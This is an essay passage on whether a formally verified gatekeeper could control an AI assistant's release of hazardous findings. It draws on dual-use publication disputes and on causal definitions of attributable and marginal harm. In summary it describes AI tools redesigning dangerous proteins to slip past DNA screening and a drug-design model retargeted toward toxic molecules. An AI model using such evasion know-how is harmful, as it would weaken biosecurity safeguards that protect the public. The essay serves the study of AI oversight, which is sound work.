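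Even so, the Spec relied on facts outside the output. It let a model translate or summarise most restricted material that the user had supplied, on the grounds that this added minimal risk because the user already had it. The rule therefore depended on whether the material was new to that user. A separate rule on illicit behaviour used the example of a request for the volume of a sphere with a radius of one metre. The model could answer someone who merely mentioned a bomb, but had to refuse someone who wanted help building one. The correct answer is the same number in both cases, so a checker that saw only the answer could not apply the rule. The Spec was still the company's "formal framework for model behavior" in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), though "formal" here does not mean mathematical.

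*AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the MLCommons consortium, sorts hazardous content in AI responses into physical, non-physical and contextual hazards. Human annotators use this taxonomy to judge what a response contains, and its developers state that they did not design it to assess the risk of actual harm. That limit is sensible for a benchmark, but it means that a verifier could prove a report free of all the listed content without proving anything about whether the report could lead to actual harm, such as poisonings.

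*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, keeps severity in the assessment and relies on people to judge it. It starts from a narrower category, the "information hazard of concern", which someone could misuse with little or no modification to create a significant threat with broad consequences. Researchers answer 26 questions across two forms, on matters such as novelty, accessibility and who might misuse the results. They also score likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5, and a five-by-five grid converts the scores into a risk group. For example, if likelihood is 3 and consequence is 2, the framework recommends publishing the results without the methods or sensitive datasets.

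RAND supplies a spreadsheet that can do this arithmetic. But the scores are human judgements, and researchers may answer "I don't know" to some questions about preventing and detecting misuse. Atanda and colleagues also warn that grids of this kind work badly for small probabilities, because chances of 0.01% and 1% can receive the same score. For an attack that would kill 1,000 people, those chances correspond to 0.1 and 10 expected deaths. They recommend more direct calculations for unlikely but grave events, but these calculations would need the probabilities that are hardest to estimate.

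For datasets, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Higher levels place stricter controls on data that would contribute more to dangerous capabilities in an AI model trained on them. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) presents the proposal in the journal *Science*. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, explained in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that the worry is not about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

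Once experts have assigned a level to a dataset, a program only has to read the label. Assigning the level is harder, because the definitions depend on what someone could reasonably expect a model to learn from the data. Two biological models whose developers had left out certain viral data performed worse on related tasks, which is some evidence for the approach. But the scheme assumes that dangerous capabilities come from closely related data, and Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues say it would need revision if models could generalise well enough from other kinds of data. They describe the levels as hypotheses and ask for experiments that would turn them into "objective, readily applicable classifications".

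They would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. A file's status could then change overnight even though its contents had not. The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a writer at the University of Virginia, considers how the scheme would have worked early in the COVID-19 outbreak. An exemption is difficult to apply that early, because scientists need the data before officials can be sure how significant the outbreak is.

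A drug company could adopt a similar scheme. Toxicologists would give each of its records a level, and Schneider's rule would forbid the assistant from sending anything after reading a record above level 2. But the levels apply to existing records, and the finding about the side effect is new. If the assistant worked it out entirely from level 0 papers, the rule would allow the assistant to send it, unless a toxicologist noticed that the finding was more dangerous than any of its sources.

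## Disputes over publishing dangerous research

A labelling scheme covers a dangerous new finding only if a toxicologist happens to notice the danger. Scientists, editors and judges have made such judgements for decades, usually in a hurry. Their decisions are the closest available test cases for a gatekeeper, and the best documented concerns bird flu.

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that seldom infects people, but by 2011 about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Nobody knew whether it could spread through the air between mammals. In 2006 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) convened a panel on flu research, and the panel called for experiments on how bird flu might begin to spread between people. NIH then funded Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin and Tokyo. The panel thought hard about laboratory safety, but one member,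 Robert Webster, recalled in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface".

Both teams produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory substitute for people. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and later to journalists covering it, according to Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

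The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review both papers. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal authority over publication. On 12 October, couriers began delivering the manuscripts to eight of its members, with instructions to destroy them after review. The rest of the 22 voting members and about two dozen non-voting members and advisers soon joined the discussion. So nearly fifty people connected with the board were involved before it reached a decision, in addition to the two teams and the journals' staff and referees.

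On 21 November, after five and a half weeks and hundreds of emails, the board unanimously advised the journals to redact the papers. The journals would print the conclusions, and only approved scientists and health officials would receive the methods and data. The board had never recommended such a restriction before. One member, Arturo Casadevall, had disliked the idea of redaction but came to think that the experiments were too easy to repeat. Another, Michael Osterholm, told colleagues several times, "You can't unring a bell," arguing that publication could not be undone.

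The government announced the advice on 20 December. On 20 January 2012, the two teams and other flu researchers agreed to suspend some H5N1 experiments for 60 days. According to official statements collected in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February, where they read the full and redacted papers under tight security. They agreed that redaction was not viable because public health agencies urgently needed the results. Nobody had a practical way to send the details to the right laboratories around the world and keep them confidential. Some participants added that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing parts, because the methods were not new.

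Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, had assumed that a system for selective access already existed. He learned otherwise only after the board had given its advice, according to CIDRAP's *With new data, NSABB may revisit H5N1 studies*. Ken Berns, a board member, explained in *One Study, Two Paths* that "no agency was willing to take it on". Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws would make it impossible to set one up quickly.

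Views of the danger were also changing. At the Geneva meeting, Fouchier and Kawaoka explained that their viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which some people had not understood. New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) reported that on 29 February, Fouchier told a Washington conference of about a thousand biodefence experts that the press had exaggerated the threat.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to review revised manuscripts. Redaction had been ruled out in practice, so members could vote only for full publication or none. Having read the same manuscripts and questioned the same authors, they voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority held that the data were "not immediately enabling", because the mutations did not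 appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The minority called Fouchier's data "immediately and directly enabling", because his viruses appeared to be as dangerous as the natural strain.

David Relman, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said he had seen no new data that made the virus look less dangerous. Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reported on a leaked letter of 12 April in which Osterholm complained that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred" and called the classified security briefing useless. NIH had paid for the research, ran the board and funded some of its members. One of them, Michael Imperiale, admitted that the risk of offending NIH had crossed his mind, though he said he had followed his conscience in voting to publish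 both papers. Paul Keim, the acting chair, said that even the twelve who voted for publication were uneasy about how dangerous the virus was.

Kawaoka's paper appeared on 2 May 2012 and Fouchier's on 22 June, according to a National Academies timeline. The pause on experiments, planned for 60 days, lasted until January 2013. MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium* reported that all 40 scientists who had signed the letter announcing the pause then signed another to end it. They argued that a virus of this kind might emerge in nature, so the benefits of studying it outweighed the risks. No public evidence connects either paper with an attack or an accidental release.

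### From the hydrogen bomb to horsepox

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small American political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and said all his information came from unclassified sources. The editors had sent drafts to outside reviewers, and a worried academic passed one to the Department of Energy. The editors later sent the department a final draft themselves. On 9 March, at the government's request, Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication, and later that month he issued a preliminary injunction.

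Warren gave his reasons in the U.S. District Court's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). The government predicted that the article would help more countries acquire hydrogen bombs, while the editors predicted that it would expose a futile system of secrecy and improve public debate. Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He decided the matter on the "disparity of risk". He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would damage press freedom, but people can eventually correct even serious losses of freedom. Wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war.

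The injunction lasted about six months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources for the supposed secret and complaining that the government's own court filings had in effect confirmed Morland's design. The department classified their letter, but seven newspapers published it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. After another newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a hobbyist who had worked out his own design, the government dropped its case. *The Progressive* ran the article in November. India and North Korea have since announced hydrogen-bomb tests, but there is no public evidence that the article helped either.

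In 2001 Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. The dispute began after publication, when the result could no longer be withheld. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and critics feared that someone might use the result to make a smallpox virus that could defeat the vaccine. The Australian government had considered publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise create something similar without realising the danger. Lewis and colleagues report that some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, since it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough. Other scientists at the researchers' institution thought that the team could have predicted the result and should never have done the experiment.

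In 2005 two teams were ready to publish papers on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed at least 50 million people. The NSABB, whose members had taken office only that June, recommended full publication. Authors, editors and referees already had the manuscripts. Supporters expected the work to improve vaccines and drugs, but the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in the *New York Times* that releasing the virus's genome was extremely foolish. No one is known to have used the papers to cause harm. Keim, who took part in the decision, later regretted that the board had not had more time to deliberate, partly because of the effect the decision might have had on policy.

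The horsepox paper came out in *PLOS ONE* on 19 January 2018. A Canadian team had built the horsepox virus from manufactured DNA, with funding from a company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is harmless to people but closely related to smallpox. The company had announced its vaccine project in March 2017, and the journal *Science* reported on the synthesis that July, so the main result had been public for about six months when the paper appeared. Two of the researchers, Noyce and Evans, wrote in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018) that they had also informed the WHO of their research interests and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper.

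Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm, more transparency*, argued that the horsepox paper lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox, though nobody is known to have made it this way. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for the vaccine weak and the business case weaker. Noyce and Evans replied that talented scientists don't need a blueprint, and that the work requires advanced training, insider knowledge and uncommon facilities. That may be true of the most and the least capable readers, but it doesn't really address the readers a paper helps most, who have the training and equipment and lack only the last few insights.

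### Cases involving AI

The closest real case to the drug-research assistant comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment its researchers ran for a talk on misuse at a Swiss conference. They normally used an AI model to design drugs while avoiding toxicity, but for the talk they set it to favor toxic molecules. In less than six hours, it generated about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

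The researchers made none of the molecules. They presented the experiment at the conference and then published a general account without a list of the new designs. They predicted that others could do the same with public data and software, and hoped the paper would alert their field. Designing a poison on a computer is much easier than making and using it, so it is hard to tell how much the experiment added to anyone's abilities. The researchers noted that they could delete the designs but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused the work.

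Three years later, a team led from Microsoft handled a dangerous result differently. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen out requests for dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) showed that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening programs no longer recognised them. The team began the work in 2023 and told the programs' developers and government officials long before publishing. Several developers then improved their programs, although about 3% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work still got through.

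*Science* published the paper in October 2025 without the sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, holds that material and decides who may see it, with stricter conditions for the more hazardous parts. The NSABB had wanted a similar arrangement for the H5N1 papers in 2011, but no agency would run it. There is no public figure for how many people knew the details before publication. The improved screening is a documented benefit, and so far there is no known misuse.

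In the most recent case, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and did not say how many people knew about them.

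The companies predicted no immediate threat to the public, but warned that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. They urged everyone to adopt newer cryptographic standards that do not share the weaknesses, and brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027. The announcement carries some risk, since other capable laboratories can learn from it that the weaknesses exist and that AI models can find them. Presumably the companies accepted that risk because many organisations must replace their own systems to fix the problem, and few would hurry without a reason.

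### Review came late

In most of these cases, people outside the research team knew the main result before anyone decided whether to release it. The NSABB began reviewing the H5N1 papers a month after the Malta conference, and Judge Warren ruled on an article that several reviewers had already read. After its second H5N1 review, the board wrote that institutions should identify such problems long before a manuscript is ready. A US policy released during that review required federal agencies to review and monitor certain risky projects they fund.

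The H5N1 board could at most limit how much further the details spread. A gatekeeper could still keep a finding secret by blocking the report, because it examines the draft before any person has read it. Anthropic and OpenAI were in a similar position, since the discoveries came from their own unreleased models.

Early review does not guarantee a good decision. The drug company might also need to check its chemists' questions, because an assistant told to explain a toxic effect will probably find something hazardous. The H5N1 teams did what the 2006 panel had recommended, and the panel could have considered misuse five years before the board did.

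Late review also makes suppression more visible, and Bostrom warned that visibly concealing a secret can draw attention to it. In the *Progressive* case, the government had to argue in court that Morland's article contained real secrets, and its critics thought this revealed more than the public sources did. A gatekeeper might have the same effect on a smaller scale. If it usually releases reports within an hour but holds one back for a week, the chemists, who know which compounds the assistant was studying, will know that it has found something.

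### Experts disagreed about the same facts

A verifier needs a world model, and experts would have written different ones in these cases. If modellers had represented the two H5N1 papers using only the NSABB majority's view in March 2012, both papers would have passed. If they had used nondeterminism to cover every credible view, the proof would also have had to hold under the minority's assumptions, and Fouchier's paper would have failed. Kawaoka's might still have passed, since even the minority considered his data less immediately useful for harm.

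Covering every credible view thus gives each credible dissenter a veto. That might be acceptable for a paper as worrying as Fouchier's, but a company that consulted enough toxicologists could probably find one who objected to almost any useful report. The modellers would also have to decide who counts as credible, which was disputed in 2012, when Osterholm complained that the organisers had invited too many flu researchers with an interest in the outcome.

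Asking more experts does not necessarily settle a dispute either. Warren considered appointing a panel to advise him but concluded that it would only add to the opinions on each side. After reading the experts' statements, he wrote that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals can hold diametrically opposite opinions" on the questions before him. He resolved the disagreement with a rule that gives more weight to the error that is worse and less reversible. A verifier could apply that rule if someone specified how severe each error would be.

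However, the rule does not always favour secrecy. If health officials miss the start of a pandemic because they lack the details of a study, the resulting deaths are also irreversible. In March 2012, the NSABB majority explicitly counted the risks of withholding the H5N1 data, including damage to preparations for a pandemic. Warren found no comparable public need for technical details of a hydrogen bomb.

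The votes also depended on the available choices. Keim and several colleagues said after the second review that they would still have preferred controlled access. The 12-to-6 result was therefore a judgement that full publication was better than none, and some members of the majority might have voted differently if controlled access had been an option. A company should set up any controlled-access system before its gatekeeper needs one.

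### The case for openness

The strongest argument for publishing the H5N1 papers was that defenders needed the details. Laboratories that monitor birds could look for the mutations in samples and give early warning of a dangerous strain, and the data might help officials choose which vaccines to prepare. Many of those laboratories were in countries where H5N1 was circulating. Governments there shared virus samples under an international agreement that had taken years to negotiate, and some of their officials saw redaction as Americans keeping the results for themselves.

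The NSABB minority doubted that these benefits would come soon. They pointed out that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread, and that the virus might evolve by a different route in nature than in the laboratory. Watching for the published mutations could then distract from more important ones. This seems a fair criticism of the claim that publication was urgent, though it does not show the details would never be useful.

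Openness also helps scientists correct mistakes about how dangerous a finding is. According to Lewis and colleagues, when other laboratories received samples of the toxin whose sequence its discoverers had withheld, their results contradicted the claim that existing antitoxins did not work. Secrecy had delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than first thought. A gatekeeper that blocks a report because of an incorrect toxicity estimate would similarly prevent outsiders from finding the error.

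Another argument against restricting access is that nobody knows in advance who will make good use of a result. *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* (Zimmer, 2011) quotes a virologist who argued that unknown scientists with a fresh view often do the best experiments. A list of approved readers will tend to consist of people the organisers already know. The loss is easy to underestimate because nobody can point to the experiments that the excluded scientists would have done.

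These arguments apply more strongly to some parts of a paper than to others. The WHO needed to know that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, and the mutations were useful to surveillance laboratories. In software and cryptography, defenders can often act on a warning without seeing a working attack, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI could urge people to change systems while withholding their methods. In the drug-research example, the company's chemists need to know which compound to avoid, but they may not need an explanation that would let somebody else reproduce the side effect.

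### Why the lack of known misuse proves little

None of the disputed publications has led to a known attack, but this is weak evidence that the warnings were exaggerated, because the record is short. By December 2026, the mousepox, 1918 influenza, H5N1 and horsepox publications had been available for about 25, 21, 14 and 8 full years, or 68 years in total, counting the two H5N1 papers as one.

Suppose that each publication has the same chance p of leading to a misuse in any year, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no misuse in all 68 years is

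(1 − p)^68.

If p is 4.3%, this is about 5%, so by the usual statistical standard, the record cannot rule out an annual chance of about 4% per publication. That would be an enormous risk for something that could start a pandemic.

The record is also bad at distinguishing between smaller risks. Imagine that an optimist puts p at 0.01% and a pessimist puts it at 0.5%, and that a neutral observer initially considers them equally likely to be right. The optimist expected 68 quiet years with probability 99%, and the pessimist with probability 71%. After the quiet years, the observer should give the optimist a probability of

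0.99 / (0.99 + 0.71) ≈ 58%.

That is a small change from 50%, although the two estimates differ by a factor of fifty. If a misuse killed as many people as the 1918 pandemic, the expected deaths per year from each publication would be 5,000 by the optimist's estimate and 250,000 by the pessimist's.

This calculation assumes that every misuse would become public. But an attempt may fail without anyone noticing, and a government that discovers one may keep it secret. A state weapons programme has no reason to disclose which papers saved it time. If the public would learn of half of all misuses, the observer's confidence that the optimist is right rises to only 54%.

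The cases are not a random sample either. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got a surprising and potentially hazardous result, destroyed their virus stocks, and never published it. If those stories are true, the most dangerous findings may be missing from the record, in which case the published ones would make a policy of releasing everything look safer than it is.

No misuse is known to have followed either the findings that researchers withheld or those that journals printed in full, so these cases are not evidence that secrecy works. Even a confirmed attack would be hard to interpret, because an attacker who owned a copy of a disputed paper might have succeeded without it or might have learned the crucial step from a textbook.

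### Would others have found it anyway?

Almost every defender of publication argued that the information would have come out anyway. Morland's side pointed to public sources, Noyce and Evans wrote that attempts to oppose technological advances had failed for centuries, and the flu researchers argued that nature might produce the same kind of virus. Some of these claims may well be right, but hardly anyone tested them.

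The *Progressive* case includes two informal tests of whether outsiders could design a hydrogen bomb, with opposite results. George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable design, but none had succeeded. Morland, who had taken only five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, produced a design in six months, largely by visiting weapons plants and interviewing people. Hansen later produced a less accurate design without having seen Morland's article, but he wrote it during the lawsuit, when the government's reaction had already shown that amateurs could get close.

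The two H5N1 teams reached the same general conclusion by different methods, which suggests that others could have done so too, but both were leading groups funded by the NIH to answer much the same question. Similarly, the discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that a laboratory with comparable models could find the weaknesses, but much weaker evidence that a criminal without such models could. The companies withheld the exact timing, so outsiders cannot tell how far apart the discoveries were.

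A better test would be to give the research question, but not the answer, to people with about the same skills and resources as the likely misusers, and record how long they take to answer it. For some hazards this would be too dangerous, because a successful team would know the answer.

A finding that others would eventually make can still do harm if it comes out early. Warren accepted that more countries might acquire the hydrogen bomb in time, but noted that only five had done so in the twenty-six years since the first American test. If a poisoner would have needed ten years to discover what the assistant found, releasing the report lets him act ten years sooner, and doctors may lose that time to develop an antidote. To account for this, a verifier would need an estimate of what each kind of reader would have learned, and when, if the assistant had released nothing.

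## Defining the harm that one output adds

In the first year of the Safeguarded AI programme, Dalrymple suggested, as an example of a safety specification, an upper limit on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Ammann kept a limit of this kind, "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual", as an example in the revised thesis of May 2026. For the drug-research assistant, the do-nothing counterfactual is what would have happened if it had released nothing.

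Some such comparison is necessary because the total risk of poisoning could exceed a limit even if the assistant said nothing. Engineers can often predict what would have happened if a robot arm had kept still, but it is harder to predict what a stranger would have done without the report. Dalrymple also wanted the programme's specifications to focus on harm from within the system, and a poisoning by a reader is not obviously harm of that kind.

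### Interventions and counterfactuals

A causal model describes the world with variables, and with equations for how some variables determine others. A very small model of the report needs four variables, each equal to 0 or 1:

- R is 1 if the assistant releases the finding.
- M is 1 if some reader wants to poison people and has everything needed except the finding.
- L is 1 if that reader would get the same information elsewhere.
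- Y is 1 if a poisoning happens.

The equation for Y is

Y = M and (R or L).

M and L are background conditions, which factors outside the model determine.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. Setting R to 0 differs from observing companies that stayed silent. Those companies may also lock up chemicals more carefully, so a low rate of poisoning among them might have nothing to do with their silence. In slightly simplified notation from *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013), Y_1 is the value Y would take if someone set R to 1, and Y_0 is the value it would take if they set R to 0.

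A *counterfactual* applies an intervention to a particular case while keeping that case's background conditions. Suppose the assistant released the finding when M was 1 and L was 0, and a poisoning followed. Setting R to 0 while keeping M and L unchanged gives Y = 0, so the poisoning would not have happened without the release. If L had been 1, the poisoning would have happened anyway.

In an experiment where thousands of similar companies tossed coins to decide whether to release similar findings, the poisoning rates in the two groups would estimate the probabilities that Y_1 = 1 and that Y_0 = 1. But each company would either release its finding or stay silent, so nobody would observe both Y_1 and Y_0 for the same company.

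### Two measures of added harm

Suppose the probability of a poisoning is 3% with the output and 2% without it. The rise in probability is then 1 percentage point:

P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1) = 3% − 2% = 1%.

Dalrymple's specification limits a different quantity, the probability that a poisoning happens with the output but would not have happened without it:

P(Y_1 = 1 and Y_0 = 0).

Here, "attributable harm" means this quantity. (His wording could also mean the probability of harm given that Y_0 = 0, but for rare harms the two are almost equal.) The attributable harm is not necessarily also 1%, because a release might prevent some poisonings as well as cause others. For instance, a doctor who has read the report might recognise the symptoms in time. The table shows two situations that would produce the same experimental results.

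| Case | If the release prevents no poisonings | If it prevents as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning with or without the output | 2% | 0% |
| Poisoning only with the output | 1% | 3% |
| Poisoning only without the output | 0% | 2% |
| No poisoning either way | 97% | 95% |

In both columns, the probability of a poisoning is 3% with the output and 2% without it. Yet the attributable harm, in the second row, is three times as large in the last column. Tian and Pearl give the general limits:

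max(0, P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1)) ≤ P(Y_1 = 1 and Y_0 = 0) ≤ min(P(Y_1 = 1), P(Y_0 = 0)).

Here the range is 1% to 3%. A larger experiment would measure the 3% and the 2% more precisely but would not narrow this range, because tighter limits require further assumptions.

If the release never prevents a poisoning, the attributable harm equals the rise, 1%. Epidemiologists call this assumption "no prevention". It is already built into the small model above, where releasing the finding can only change Y from 0 to 1, and modellers could easily make it in a large model without noticing. The assumption is hard to defend for a dual-use finding, because the company wants to release the finding to protect people.

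Without that assumption, a verifier that needs a sound limit must use the top of the range. For a rare harm, that is the full probability of harm with the output, which is 3% here. The verifier therefore cannot subtract the 2% probability of harm under silence, so comparing the output with silence does not lower the limit.

If a poisoning follows a release, the chance that it would not have happened without the release is still anywhere from one third to 100% on these figures. Additional data can sometimes reduce this uncertainty, as Tian and Pearl show with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug died, against 14 of every 1,000 in the comparison group. Among people who chose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 users died, against 28 of every 1,000 non-users. A simple calculation from the experiment alone puts the chance that the drug was responsible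 for a user's death at 12.5%. Combining both sets of figures shows that everyone who chose the drug and died would have survived without it. But the attributable harm across the whole population could still be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.6%.

Later work extends these methods. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the limits by using incomplete knowledge of how the causes are connected. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives limits for causes and outcomes with more than two values, so a company could use it to compare a full report, a redacted one and silence. Both methods still need data, and no company has data on thousands of comparable disclosures.

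*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a debate among statisticians about which measure should guide medical decisions. In its account, Dawid and Senn would treat a patient whenever treatment improves the average chance of recovery. Mueller and Pearl would also consider how many patients die from the treatment who would have recovered without it, and may give those deaths extra weight.

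The choice of measure can decide whether a report is released. Suppose a release would lower the overall risk of death from 3% to 2%, and the company counts each death it causes as heavily as two that it prevents. If the release kills no one and saves 1% of people, the company should release the report. If it kills 2% and saves 3%, the weighted harm is 4 against a benefit of 3, and the company should withhold it. No experiment could tell the company which situation it was in. The rise in overall risk therefore seems the better measure for a gatekeeper, because evidence can settle its value. However, it doesn't show when a release causes some people's deaths while preventing others'.

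### When silence counts as harmless

When outputs are compared with silence, two outputs with the same overall result can differ in how much harm they do, as a medical example shows. A disease kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment A cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment B cures 80% and kills 20%. Overall, 80% of patients survive with either treatment, yet doctors prefer A. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) explains this preference by comparing each treatment with a default action, here no treatment. By that standard, A harms nobody, while B harms the 10% of patients whom it kills but who would have survived untreated.

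Beckers and colleagues object that a hospital treating nobody would then harm nobody. They compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment. By their count, B harms 20% of patients and A harms 16%, the share who die after A but would have survived with B.

The do-nothing specification treats the assistant like that hospital. If the assistant withholds the finding and patients die of the side effect, it has added no harm by this definition. Dalrymple's plan includes separate specifications for how well a system performs its task, so the company could count the lost benefit there, but the safety proof would give no reason to suspect that anything had gone wrong.

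*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaces the default action with a default level of wellbeing, so an action harms someone only if the person ends up below that level. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but perhaps not in a European country where nobody expects one. Similarly, withholding the finding would harm patients if they could reasonably expect a drug company to warn them of known side effects. The definition does not determine what people may expect, and Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people will disagree. The company would have to choose the level before the verifier could use the definition.

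### Two systems release the same finding

Suppose a rival company's assistant makes the same discovery, and both companies release it on the same day. This is not far-fetched, given that Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the same area of cryptography. A poisoner needs only one of the reports. If R_A and R_B represent the two releases, and nobody else has the finding, then

Y = M and (R_A or R_B).

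Each company can truthfully say that its silence would have changed nothing. If each verifier takes the other company's release as given, both the rise and the attributable harm are zero. Both proofs are correct, so both companies release their reports, and the poisoner gets a finding he would not have had if both had stayed silent.

Beckers and colleagues tried to avoid such results by using a better definition of cause. Besides the condition on wellbeing, they require that the action, rather than some alternative, caused the bad outcome rather than a better one. They take their definition of cause from Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). To test whether an action caused an outcome, one changes the action and may hold other variables fixed, but only at the values they actually had. If the outcome then changes, the action was a cause, provided that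 no part of it would have been enough alone.

This works well when one source causes the harm before another would have. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. But Billy's rock did not hit it. Holding that fact fixed, if we remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Likewise, if the poisoner used company A's report and never opened company B's, company A's release was a cause of the poisoning and company B's was not.

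The definition is less helpful if the poisoner reads both reports and either would have been enough. Company B did release its report, so if we hold that fixed, he has the finding whatever company A does. The two releases are a cause only when taken together, and each is "part of a cause". *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) analyzes the same structure using a forest fire that both lightning and an arsonist start, and gives each a responsibility of one half.

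Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) explain in *Graded Causation and Defaults* that an older version of the definition treats each source as a cause because it allows a comparison with a world without the other source. Modellers could use that version, since most of what Beckers and colleagues say does not depend on the choice. But Halpern revised the older versions because of counterexamples, and he knew of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one.

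Sharing responsibility does not limit the total harm either. If a hundred systems release the same finding, each has a responsibility of 1%, and a rule that permits any output with a responsibility of 1% or less would allow all hundred. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) considers fishermen who together exhaust a fishery, although none of them could have saved it alone. Treated as a single agent, the group could have acted differently and is almost fully to blame. It seems right to treat the two drug companies as a single agent too, but each gatekeeper controls only its own company's report.

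The modellers can do better by leaving the rival's choice open. The proof must then also hold if the rival stays silent, in which case company A's release adds the full harm and its gatekeeper blocks the report. Company B's gatekeeper blocks its report for the same reason. The modellers may include another party's release as a fact only if it has already happened, for example if the finding is already on a public website.

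Computation is a smaller obstacle. In the worst case, the time needed to decide whether an action caused harm probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small enough for a computer to check every possibility.

### Baselines that move

AI companies already use a comparison like this when they assess *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to a baseline. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model. GovAI also notes that some companies' policies let them reduce safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

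It is reasonable to compare a model with what people can already get. If it only reproduces capabilities that are cheap and available elsewhere, its added risk is minimal, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) puts it. But small additions can accumulate if every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the annual risk of a poisoning starts at 2%, and each release may add up to 1 percentage point to the existing risk. After ten releases the risk could be 12%, even if every company complied. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" dynamic.

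When several developers each pose a large risk, marginal risk can also make each one look harmless. A reply to the forum post *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. If one developer stops, that chance falls only to 96%, so each developer's marginal risk is 3.2 percentage points.

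A fixed baseline would prevent this drift. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline that includes the riskiest models already available with one that includes only, for instance, the technology of 2023. In the poisoning example, a limit of 1 point above the original 2% would stop the second release. However, a later company might have to withhold a useful report because of risks that others created, even though withholding it would not reduce those risks.

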